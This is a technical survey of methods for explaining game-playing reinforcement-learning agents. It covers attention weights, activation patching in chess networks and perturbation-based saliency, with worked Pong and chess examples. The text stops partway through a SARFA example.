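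Self-attention can reveal relations between objects. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built Box-World, a puzzle in which an agent collects coloured keys and opens boxes containing further keys until it reaches a gem. Opening the wrong box makes the puzzle unsolvable. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. Because keys and locks had matching colours, the network might only have been comparing colours, so the researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary pairings of keys and locks. The pattern remained. The agent also solved 97% of levels that required a key-lock pair it had never needed in training, compared with 13% for an agent without the attention module.

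This is good evidence that the network had learned which keys open which locks. But the attention weights only partly explain a move, because they reflect the options available to the agent. When a key fits two locks and one leads to a dead end, a person will want to know why the agent chose the other. Also, the "objects" were cells of a processed image, and the researchers themselves matched these cells to keys and locks.

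In *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) placed attention on predicates instead and read the weights as rules. Their network assigns a weight to each predicate at each reasoning step and to each possible rule length. A rule's confidence is the product of its predicates' weights and the weight for its length. For example, if a rule's two predicates have weights of 0.9 and 0.8 and rules of length two have a weight of 0.5, its confidence is 0.36. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, one resulting rule was to move to the door if the man has the key and the key opens the door.

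Ma and colleagues picked the rules by hand from those with the highest weights and acknowledge that the rules aren't always true. One of their rules for stacking blocks is to move X to M if X is on Y, Y is on Z and Z is on M. In a tower of four blocks, this rule covers moving the second-highest block to the floor while the top block is still on it.

### Attention over facts in a text adventure

In a text adventure, the player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "take egg". *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents SHA-KG, an agent that stores what it has read as a graph of facts, divided into four parts. The agent attends first to the pieces of text and then to the parts of the graph. In one example, the part with the objects in the current room had the highest attention weight, and the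 agent chose "lower implement", which earned a reward.

SHA-KG computes many weights for each part of the graph, which Xu and colleagues combined by summing the 25 largest. They also tried summing the 10 largest, averaging the 25 largest and summing all of them, and kept the version they found best for interpreting the process. This is a sensible way to make a readable figure, but it favors explanations that look plausible.

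SHA-KG could point to a part of the graph, but not to a particular fact. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, which was designed to point to particular facts and put them into sentences.

At each step, HEX-RL uses a language model to answer questions such as "What am I carrying?" from the game's text. The answers become objects in the graph, and the questions become the relations between them. The agent then sorts the resulting facts into four sub-graphs: attributes of objects, things the player has, things in the room, and other information such as how places connect.

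The network combines text and facts in two stages. Here g encodes the whole graph, o the four pieces of text (room description, game feedback, inventory and previous action), and g′ the four sub-graphs:

Text stage: α = softmax(W_l·h + b_l), with h = tanh(W_o·o ⊕ (W_g·g + b_g))

q = g + Σ α_i ⊙ o_i

Fact stage: α′ = softmax(W_H·h′ + b_H), with h′ = tanh(W_g′·g′ ⊕ (W_q·q + b_q))

v = q + Σ α′_i ⊙ g′_i

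The W and b terms are learned numbers, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The symbol ⊕ adds the same list to each text piece or sub-graph, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network adds the two sources together and uses learned weights to produce the score, instead of taking a dot product of query and key. The result v determines the command, which the agent builds by picking a phrase such as "take ___" and filling the gap with an object from its graph.

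Explanations use only α′, the weights of the fact stage. The program adds up these weights for each object in the sub-graphs, selects the objects with the highest totals and retrieves the facts attached to them. (The equations as printed define weights on the encoding of each sub-graph, and the paper doesn't explain how these become weights on single objects.) Templates then turn the facts into sentences. For example, (player, has, key) becomes "I have key". The explanation for "take egg" was "egg is interactable".

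The last equation adds q, which contains the whole graph and all the text, to the weighted facts. Information can therefore reach the decision without passing through the weights reported in the explanation. The architecture doesn't ensure that the selected facts are the ones that most influenced the action, although Peng and colleagues describe them that way.

"Egg is interactable" is also a weak reason, because it would fit "open egg" or "throw egg" equally well. Some of the facts are wrong. In an example the paper presents as a success, the explanation for the command "open bottle" included "I have bottle", although the room description places the bottle on the kitchen table.

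### Explaining a whole game with three filters

Attention covers only one step at a time, but many steps in a text adventure only make sense later. In Zork, the player picks up a lamp early, receives no points for it, and needs it much later in a dark place. HEX-RL therefore saves 300 games played by the trained agent and uses three filters to find the steps that explain one another.

For an earlier step A and a later step B, the first filter estimates P(A | B), the share of games with B that also contain A. Every game in which the agent opened the egg also contained "take egg", so the probability is 1, and opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it. The filter keeps pairs above 0.5 and works backwards from the goal. But co-occurrence doesn't prove that one step was necessary for the other. If the agent begins every game with the same pointless move, that move has a probability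 of 1 given any later step.

The second filter uses a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. It keeps a later step only if its action is among the 20 the model ranks as most likely in that context. Peng and colleagues hoped this would make the explanations more natural. It probably does, but it also favours steps a human player would have taken, and an agent may have succeeded by taking different ones.

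The third filter keeps steps that share an object or a place, earned a reward, or had a value estimate far from zero. In one example, the agent's route ran from a kitchen to a jewelled egg, and the filters kept only two steps, climbing the tree and taking the egg. The filters did badly when many routes led to the same goal. The agent could reach the house in so many ways that no step before "open window" stood out, so the explanation contained only that step.

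### Did the explanations cost performance?

Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL on nine games from Jericho, a standard collection of text adventures for AI agents. They compared it with SHA-KG and three other agents. LSTM-A2C uses only the text, KG-A2C extracts facts with fixed rules, and Q*BERT extracts them by question answering but lacks HEX-RL's attention over sub-graphs. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training. HEX-RL's scores are for the version that was also rewarded for discovering new facts.

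| Game | LSTM-A2C | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Q*BERT | HEX-RL | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zork1 | 27 | 34 | 33.6 | 35 | 30.2 | 350 |
| library | 8.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.8 | 30 |
| detective | 141 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 274 | 276.9 | 360 |
| balances | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.0 | 51 |
| pentari | 50.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50 | 44.7 | 70 |
| ztuu | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 100 |
| ludicorp | 14.4 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 | 150 |
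| deephome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| temple | 8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.6 | 35 |
| Average share of maximum | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 100% |

HEX-RL's average score was about the same as those of the other agents that use facts, and somewhat lower than Q*BERT's. It had the highest best score, at 35.8% of the maximum against 34.9% for Q*BERT. All of these agents trained for 100,000 steps. Xu and colleagues had trained SHA-KG for a million steps and reported scores of 308 on detective and 25.2 on ztuu, so the table doesn't show the best that SHA-KG could do. None of the agents came close to finishing most of the games.

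### What 40 people were asked

To evaluate single-step explanations, Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people who were mostly unfamiliar with the games. Each participant read 10 pairs of explanations from a pool of 60, drawn from three games. In each pair, one explanation came from HEX-RL's facts and the other was game text chosen by attention. For "take egg", the game text was the line about a large egg encrusted with precious jewels.

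The participants chose which explanation made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice, which sounded more like human thinking, and which helped them understand the choice. At least five people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the result. HEX-RL's explanations won on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants who preferred the text excerpts found them intuitive, though often incoherent, and thought HEX-RL's explanations were more robotic.

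All three questions measure preference. The participants saw a description, a command and two explanations, but not how the network had produced the command, so they couldn't have noticed if a fact with a high weight had not affected it. The first question also favors explanations that make the agent look right, which would be a fault whenever the agent is wrong.

The paper's other studies also rely on ratings. Participants found that explanations of whole games gave a better sense of the agent's goal than step-by-step ones, and they preferred explanations made with more of the filters. The paper never tests faithfulness. Peng and colleagues could, for example, have removed "egg is interactable" from the graph and checked whether the agent still took the egg. They would have had to leave the egg itself in the graph, because the agent can only name objects that are there, and deleting the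 egg would rule out "take egg" whatever its attention weight.

### Training attention to match human concepts

HEX-RL learns its attention from the reward alone, so it may attend to facts that no person would mention. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent, Concept-PPO, to attend to what people consider important. The agent plays Atari games from images, but its explanations use a fixed list of concepts, such as player, ball and opponent in Pong.

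People first label a small set of game images, marking which patches matter and which concept each one shows. A separate network learns to imitate these labels and then supplies them throughout the agent's training. The agent computes a mask m, which indicates how relevant each patch is, and a table A of attention weights between patches and concepts. Training minimises

total loss = playing loss + ψ × (‖m − m_guide‖² + λ × ‖A − A_guide‖²)

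where m_guide and A_guide are the imitated human labels, the second difference covers only the patches that remain after masking, and ψ and λ set the strength of the guidance. In Pong, the agent scored 20.2, against 20.6 for an ordinary agent trained for the same time, and it scored higher in the five other games tested.

Ji and colleagues argue mathematically that their explanations are faithful. The agent's action scores are

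action scores = Σ_c γ_c × β_c

where γ_c is the average attention to concept c over all patches, and β_c is a list of action scores that belongs to that concept. The weights enter the decision directly, with no route around them, which is a real improvement on HEX-RL.

However, β_c is the same in every state, and γ_c doesn't record where a concept is. If the attention matched the human labels perfectly, the ball would have about the same γ whether it was above or below the paddle, and the agent would have no basis for choosing a direction. The agent plays Pong well, so if the program follows the published formulas, the average weights must vary in ways that the labels don't capture. They can because an earlier attention step mixes information from all patches. The weight on "ball" might then depend on the enemy paddle, as the feature named "ball below" did in the invented policy.

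To test this, the researchers asked 30 people to watch videos of explanations from four methods, including the attention maps from Mott and colleagues. They didn't change the game or the input. For each of the four heads in the Pong maps, 32% to 43% of participants couldn't tell what it was focusing on. With Concept-PPO, 86% recognised that the agent was focusing on the ball, and more than 70% preferred its explanations in every game. But one of the two criteria for this preference was whether the highlighted regions matched the participant's own opinion, and the agent had been trained on human labels to highlight such regions. An agent that highlighted the ball but copied the enemy paddle could therefore have earned the same approval.

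## Does a high attention weight mean the feature drove the action?

A policy can put 90% of its attention on the ball and still choose its actions almost entirely based on the enemy paddle's position. For example, a Pong agent might attend to the ball with a weight of 0.9 and the enemy paddle with a weight of 0.1. The values, which are the information attention passes on, are 0.02 per unit that the ball is below the agent's own paddle and 2 per unit that the enemy paddle is below it. In the usual example state, the ball is 20 units below the agent's paddle and the enemy paddle is 18 units below it.

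| Object | Weight | Value per unit | Weight × value | Contribution in the example state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| Enemy paddle | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.60 |

If the policy uses the total, 3.96, as z, the agent moves down with probability 0.981. The products 0.018 and 0.2 are close to the invented policy's coefficients of 0.02 and 0.18, so this is nearly the same policy. An attention step with weights of 0.1 on the ball and 0.9 on the enemy paddle can also compute that policy. The two agents would play almost identically, but their attention maps would support opposite explanations.

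### Where weight and influence come apart

The counterexample works because only the product of weight and value reaches the rest of the network. Training can make a weight ten times smaller and the value ten times larger without changing anything the agent does. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. In the example, the lengths are 0.36 and 3.60, which correctly ranks the enemy paddle first. But values usually have many components, and length alone doesn't show whether a feature drove the action. Two long vectors can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

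Stacking layers causes a different problem, because each layer mixes the tokens. Suppose the first layer replaces the ball's token with 0.1 × ball + 0.9 × enemy paddle, and the second layer then puts all its weight on that token. A map of the second layer would show 100% attention on the ball, even though most of that token's content now comes from the enemy paddle.

Information can also bypass attention. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, in which a residual connection adds the input of each attention step to its output. A feed-forward network, which has no attention weights, then processes each token separately. HEX-RL also has a route that bypasses its fact weights.

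### The dispute over language models

Researchers first argued about whether attention explains a model's output in work on language. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after removing the word. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not correlate consistently with either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

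Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, which they often found. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to claim that one of them explains it.

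In the earlier three-object example, the ball, enemy paddle and score display had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 20, 18 and 0, for a weighted sum of 17.7. Weights of 0.40, 0.54 and 0.06 would give the same sum, so the action would stay the same, but the explanation would switch from the ball to the enemy paddle.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search finds separate adversarial weights for each input, whereas a real model has to compute its weights for all inputs by one rule. The objection applies to the Pong example. The two sets of weights are interchangeable in the earlier state, but if the ball moves to 20, above the agent's paddle, its value becomes −20 and they lead to opposite actions. The original weights now give a sum of −9.1, so the agent goes up, while the substitute weights give 1.7, so it goes down.

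Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested attention weights in a simple diagnostic network. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Learned weights are therefore not arbitrary, but this does not show that the largest weight identifies the reason for a particular decision. The Pong example is compatible with both papers.

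How much attention weights can change without changing the predictions seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained entire models to keep the original predictions while moving attention elsewhere. The method worked for classifying texts but not for answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, suggest that classification may be different because a film review can contain several passages that each show it is favourable, so a model can attend to any of them. Ordinary Pong is similar, because the ball and the enemy paddle usually indicate the same move.

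### Can one recover the weights that count?

Naim and Asher defend attention by pointing out that the 2019 studies did not use full transformers. They also argue that a transformer could do no better than its feed-forward parts if attention had no effect on its output. The argument is surely right, but it concerns attention as a whole, not any single weight.

Their main contribution concerns identifiability, which means that only one set of weights could have produced a given output. An explanation of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have differed" needs this property. The output of one attention step is A·T, where A holds the weights and T holds one transformed value vector per token. If the number of tokens exceeds the length of a value vector by more than one, the weights can change without changing their sum or the output. The Pong example meets this condition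 because it has three objects and values of length one. Adding any multiple of (−0.9, 1, −0.1) to its weights leaves their sum and the output unchanged.

Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that lies along such harmless directions and call the rest efficient attention. In the example, the original and substitute weights both reduce to about 0.49 for the ball, 0.44 for the enemy paddle and 0.07 for the score display. In their experiments on four datasets, original and adversarial weights with the same predictions had the same efficient attention, up to rounding, and exchanging one efficient attention for another changed the predictions.

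They also say that efficient weights are never negative, so one can read them as shares, but their proof fails. With values of 3, −1 and −2 and attention weights of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, the method gives efficient weights of about −0.09, 0.48 and 0.62, and a share of −9% is hard to interpret.

Even identifiable attention weights can point to the wrong object. They do in the two-object example, where 0.9 and 0.1 are the only weights that add up to 1 and give the output 0.218 when both objects are one unit below the paddle.

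More recent evidence shows the reverse of Jain and Wallace's result: similar attention weights can accompany different outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. When the models had a strong tendency to use the word, it received 1.1% of the attention when they failed and 1.2% when they obeyed. The words "do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a single head that made the difference. The paper treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses it.

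### The head that follows the enemy general

Most attention heads in the Generals.io agent were hard to interpret, but one appeared to track the enemy's general. In the revised version of their paper, Straka and colleagues measured how closely it did so over 2,048 games of self-play, comparing the patch it attended to most on each turn with the general's true location.

| Phase of the game | Peak on the correct patch | Peak within one patch |
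|---|---|---|
| Before contact with the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess, for comparison | 1.6% | 12% |

The last phase is the least surprising, because the input then marks the general's position. While the general is hidden, the network has to infer its position, and 32% is far above chance. In one game, the attention on turn 1 covered a broad band around the agent's starting point, which fits the rule that the generals start at least 17 steps apart. By turn 55, it had narrowed to a single candidate location. Straka and colleagues suggest that the absence of an attack may have been evidence against the closer locations.

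The attention map may explain the agent's estimate of its chances better than it explains its moves. It shows the attention of a special token from which the network estimates its chance of winning, while the move probabilities come from the board tokens. The attention head is in the sixth of seven layers, so information the special token collects there can affect the move only if it passes to the board tokens in the last layer. This makes it risky to infer from the map that the agent advanced to reach the general's suspected location. An obvious test would be to switch the head off and see whether the armies still find the general.

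### Replacing one part of a computation

Researchers have run such ablations on chess transformers by setting the weights or output of one part to zero. They also use activation patching. They run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, then repeat the original run with one activation (an intermediate result) copied in from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information the decision depended on.

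Patching correctly shows that the enemy paddle drove the action, even though the agent puts 90% of its attention on the ball. Copying only the ball's contribution from an altered state, with the ball at 20, into the original run changes that contribution from 0.36 to −0.36 but lowers the probability of moving down only from 0.981 to 0.962. Doing the same for the enemy paddle, with the paddle at 20, changes its contribution from 3.60 to −4.00 and lowers the probability to 0.026.

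Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used both techniques in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. To test whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it chooses a move, they turned off the search that the engine normally adds. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

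Each altered position differed from the original by a single square or piece. Jenner and colleagues kept the alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, to find what Leela computes beyond simple heuristics. They measured each effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third-move square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

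The important information also moved between squares. The altered square mattered most in early layers, then the square of the third move, and in late layers the square of the first move. This is the mixing problem in a real network, since by the end the token for g6 contains information from other parts of the board. An attention weight on g6 in a late layer therefore doesn't reflect g6 alone.

One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, appeared to carry much of this information back from the third-move square to the first-move square. The weight connecting the two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just this weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The attention weight was important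 to the decision here, but showing that required an intervention.

Other heads followed the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook landed, so that the network could not compute what the rook would do there. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so the drop did not come simply from disturbing the network.

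These results concern difficult puzzles that the network solves, chosen because they probably require look-ahead. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the results were weaker for puzzles where it lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead along one line of play. They did not show in detail how it does so, or whether it compares several lines.

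### Heads whose importance depends on the position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 was the most important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the third move went elsewhere, but it mattered less in other kinds of puzzle. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more when all three moves landed on one square, and no single head had a strong effect when all three landed on different squares. An explanation that relies on the layer-12 head for one move therefore needs another test before it is applied to the next move.

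Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and much weaker evidence of look-ahead to the seventh. On puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often led the network to choose the other. This suggests that it considers alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. Small classifiers trained on the network's activations, called probes, could recover some information about the opponent's moves, but patching showed no significant direct effect when those moves landed on squares of their own. A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use directly.

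A head's function can also change within a game. Monroe and colleagues show a Chessformer head whose built-in preference for certain squares covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king movement later. They observed this in the maps and did not test it by intervention.

In Litman (2026), *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, the board and the network stay the same and only one input changes. The network, Maia-3, predicts human moves and receives the player's rating as an input. Litman varied the rating from 700 to 2500, ablated each of the 128 heads in turn, and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

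depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all heads. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper in a network of eight layers. It increased at every one of the 18 steps in rating. Even blunders moved deeper by 0.21 to 0.32 layers although they became less likely, so growing confidence in the move cannot be the whole cause. The head that matters for a fork at one rating may thus matter much less at another, with the same pieces on the board.

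### Breaking attention into smaller parts

Since a single head can serve several purposes at once, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated the attention of a newer Leela network with many small units, only a few of which are active on any square. They did the same for its feed-forward layers. Each attention unit has a single number as its value, and its activation on square i is

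z_i = Σ_j A_ij × v_j

where A_ij is the attention from square i to square j and v_j is the value on square j. Each term is a weight times a value, so a map of these terms avoids the error in the two-object Pong example. It can still suffer from mixing in earlier layers.

In Lin and colleagues' main case, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because the bishop on d3 guards that square. The network assigned the mate a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it assigned to a pawn capture. They identified three units that carry information from d3 to h7 about the bishop, and other units that detect defending rooks and White's pawns, and then intervened on these units.

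| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Set the three units' attention from h7 to d3 to zero | 23.4% |
| Make the network treat h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The network uses the connection between the queen's target and the bishop, but removing it causes a drop of only about five percentage points. A pawn unrelated to the mate has a far larger effect, even though an attention map linking the target to the bishop would look like an excellent explanation. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defending, which makes it less responsive to an immediate win.

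The small effect of cutting the connection may understate the bishop's role, because similar units in other layers can supply the same information. Lin and colleagues also subtracted the three units' contributions at double strength, and the probability of mate fell to 0.7%. But this reverses the signal instead of removing it, so it doesn't show how much the network normally depends on these units. The detailed account covers only one position, and the units' names are interpretations. When Lin and colleagues checked these names against rules, the name for the rook's defence was right 99.3% of the time, but several names for complex tactics were right only 65% to 75%of the time.

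### Solutions that the network finds and doesn't play

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found can work properly and still be overridden by something else in the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network and read out the move it would choose if the computation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

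A right answer in a middle layer could be luck, since the early layers play weak chess. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern as before, with strong effects on the square of the third move. Zeroing the single weight in the layer-12 head again had a large effect, cutting the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one puzzle, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the attention weight had a causal effect on a move that the network was not going to play.

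In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward layer then replaced it. Attention maps can't show this replacement because that layer has no attention weights.

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, which are general preferences acquired in training, and particularly to a preference for safety. To test this, they identified the change in activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change shortly before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

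This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. The evidence that the change simply undoes the replacement is weaker, because with the change the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that it had not solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues don't describe exactly how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several networks but ran their causal tests on only one.

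Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that training had taught the network to prefer the quiet moves in these positions. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. In 97.0% of cases, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher for the correct move than for the one it chose.

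For a forgotten puzzle, someone could trace the look-ahead through the attention heads, confirm each step by intervention, and explain a sacrifice in detail, even though the network would play a quiet move instead.

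## What does changing a feature reveal about its importance?

A network can compute one chess move internally and then play another, so evidence about its internal steps may not explain what it does. Many researchers therefore change one input feature, measure how much the output changes, and call the result the feature's saliency. Saliency depends on how much they change the feature, what they replace it with, and which output they measure.

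### A nudge or a removal

Gradient saliency measures the effect of a tiny nudge. If F is the output and x_i the feature, the score is the slope of F:

gradient saliency = ∂F/∂x_i

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. Perturbation saliency makes a larger change and compares the outputs:

perturbation saliency = F(x) − F(x with x_i replaced by b_i)

Here b_i is the baseline value, which stands for the feature's absence. This takes an extra run for each feature.

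In the usual Pong state, with the agent's paddle at 40, the ball at 60 and the enemy paddle at 58, the invented policy moves down with probability 0.974. A plausible baseline for removing an object is the height of the agent's paddle, because an object at that height gives no reason to move either way. Setting the ball to this height lowers P(down) to 0.962, while setting only the enemy paddle to it lowers P(down) to 0.599, so removal correctly identifies the enemy paddle as the main influence.

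The gradients of P(down) are 0.0005 per unit of height for the ball and 0.0045 for the enemy paddle. They rank the two objects correctly, but a reader could conclude from their small size that neither object matters. They are small because of saturation, meaning that P(down) is already close to 1, where its curve is almost flat. Each gradient is the feature's coefficient in z multiplied by P × (1 − P), which is 0.025 here, compared with 0.25 when both actions are equally likely. Extending the enemy paddle's gradient over 18 units predicts a drop of 0.08 in P(down), but the actual drop is 0.38.

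Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an extreme example, an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although moving x back to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

contribution of x_i = (x_i − b_i) × average slope along the line

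In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so x's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The contributions always add up to the total change in the output. If the Pong baseline puts all three objects at 40, P(down) rises from 0.5 to 0.974 along the line, and the method attributes 0.052 of the rise to the ball and 0.422 to the enemy paddle.

Measuring z instead of the probability also avoids saturation. Removing the ball lowers z by 0.40, and removing the enemy paddle lowers it by 3.24. The enemy paddle therefore looks about 8 times as important as the ball by the drop in z, and about 31 times as important by the drop in probability. Both ratios are correct, but they describe different outputs. If the agent always took its more likely action, neither removal would change that action, since down is still more likely even at a probability of 0.599.

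### Blurring patches and removing objects

Early saliency maps for game-playing agents used gradients over pixels, and people found them hard to interpret. Covering part of the image with a grey square is an alternative, but the square adds edges and a colour of its own, which the network may react to. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small region instead:

new frame = frame × (1 − M) + blurred frame × M

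The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades with distance. If the ball is there, the blur smears it out, so the policy gets less precise information about its position. The score for that point is half the sum of the squared changes in all the actions' logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate.

Squaring magnifies differences. If the invented policy's z is the logit for down and the logit for up is 0, the two removals score 0.08 and 5.25, a ratio of about 66. Squaring also discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether an object made an action more or less likely.

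Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents with a known shortcut. They trained agents to imitate an expert while "hint pixels" at the top of the screen encoded the expert's preferred action. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent could not be told apart by their play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels lit up for the agents that relied on them. Of 31 students who watched the Breakout agents, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

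This is good evidence that the method can find a planted cue, but weaker evidence that an object it leaves unmarked doesn't matter. The method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory, so a Pong agent could still have information about the ball's course from earlier frames. This may partly explain the finding that the agent ignored the ball while lining up its shot. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge the role of memory. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle.

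In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) removed whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their program paints over an object with the background colour and compares the Q-values of the chosen action:

object saliency = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive score means the object raises the agent's expected return, and a negative score means the object lowers it. Each score applies to an object people can name, such as a ghost or a pellet.

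*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps on 40 people with clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Participants could tell whether a map belonged to a clip 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move, half of them from maps and half from ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference.

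The prediction task is a better test than asking people which explanation they like, because their predictions can be checked against the agent's actual move. In one of the ten clips, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The screenshot group did better on another clip, so the maps seem to help mainly when the agent's priorities differ from a person's.

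### Which pieces matter for this move?

An object can be valuable without being a reason for the move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's own queen takes no part, but losing it would be a disaster whatever White played. Removing it changes the value estimate and the Q-values of all moves, so both earlier methods marked it as important.

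Black's pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it makes moving the bishop to b4 more attractive but doesn't change the value of the move to b6. A score that adds up changes over all actions therefore marks the pawn as important too.

Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each problem. For the queen, it converts Q-values into shares:

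P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over all moves a′

If â is the chosen move and s′ is the position after the removal, the specificity term is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Subtracting the same amount from every Q-value divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the moves' probabilities don't change. A piece that changes every move's Q-value equally therefore gets Δp = 0.

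The relevance term checks whether the removal reshuffles the other moves. It leaves out â, computes the remaining moves' shares R in the same way, and measures how far they have shifted:

D = Σ R(s′, a) × ln(R(s′, a) / R(s, a))

K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the alternatives keep their relative shares, D is 0 and K is 1, and K falls as D grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

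S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low, so it gives the queen 0, whereas an ordinary average would give (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

An invented position with three moves illustrates the differences. The chosen move has a Q-value of 2, and the other two have Q-values of 0. The value estimate V is the highest Q-value, so V is 2 here.

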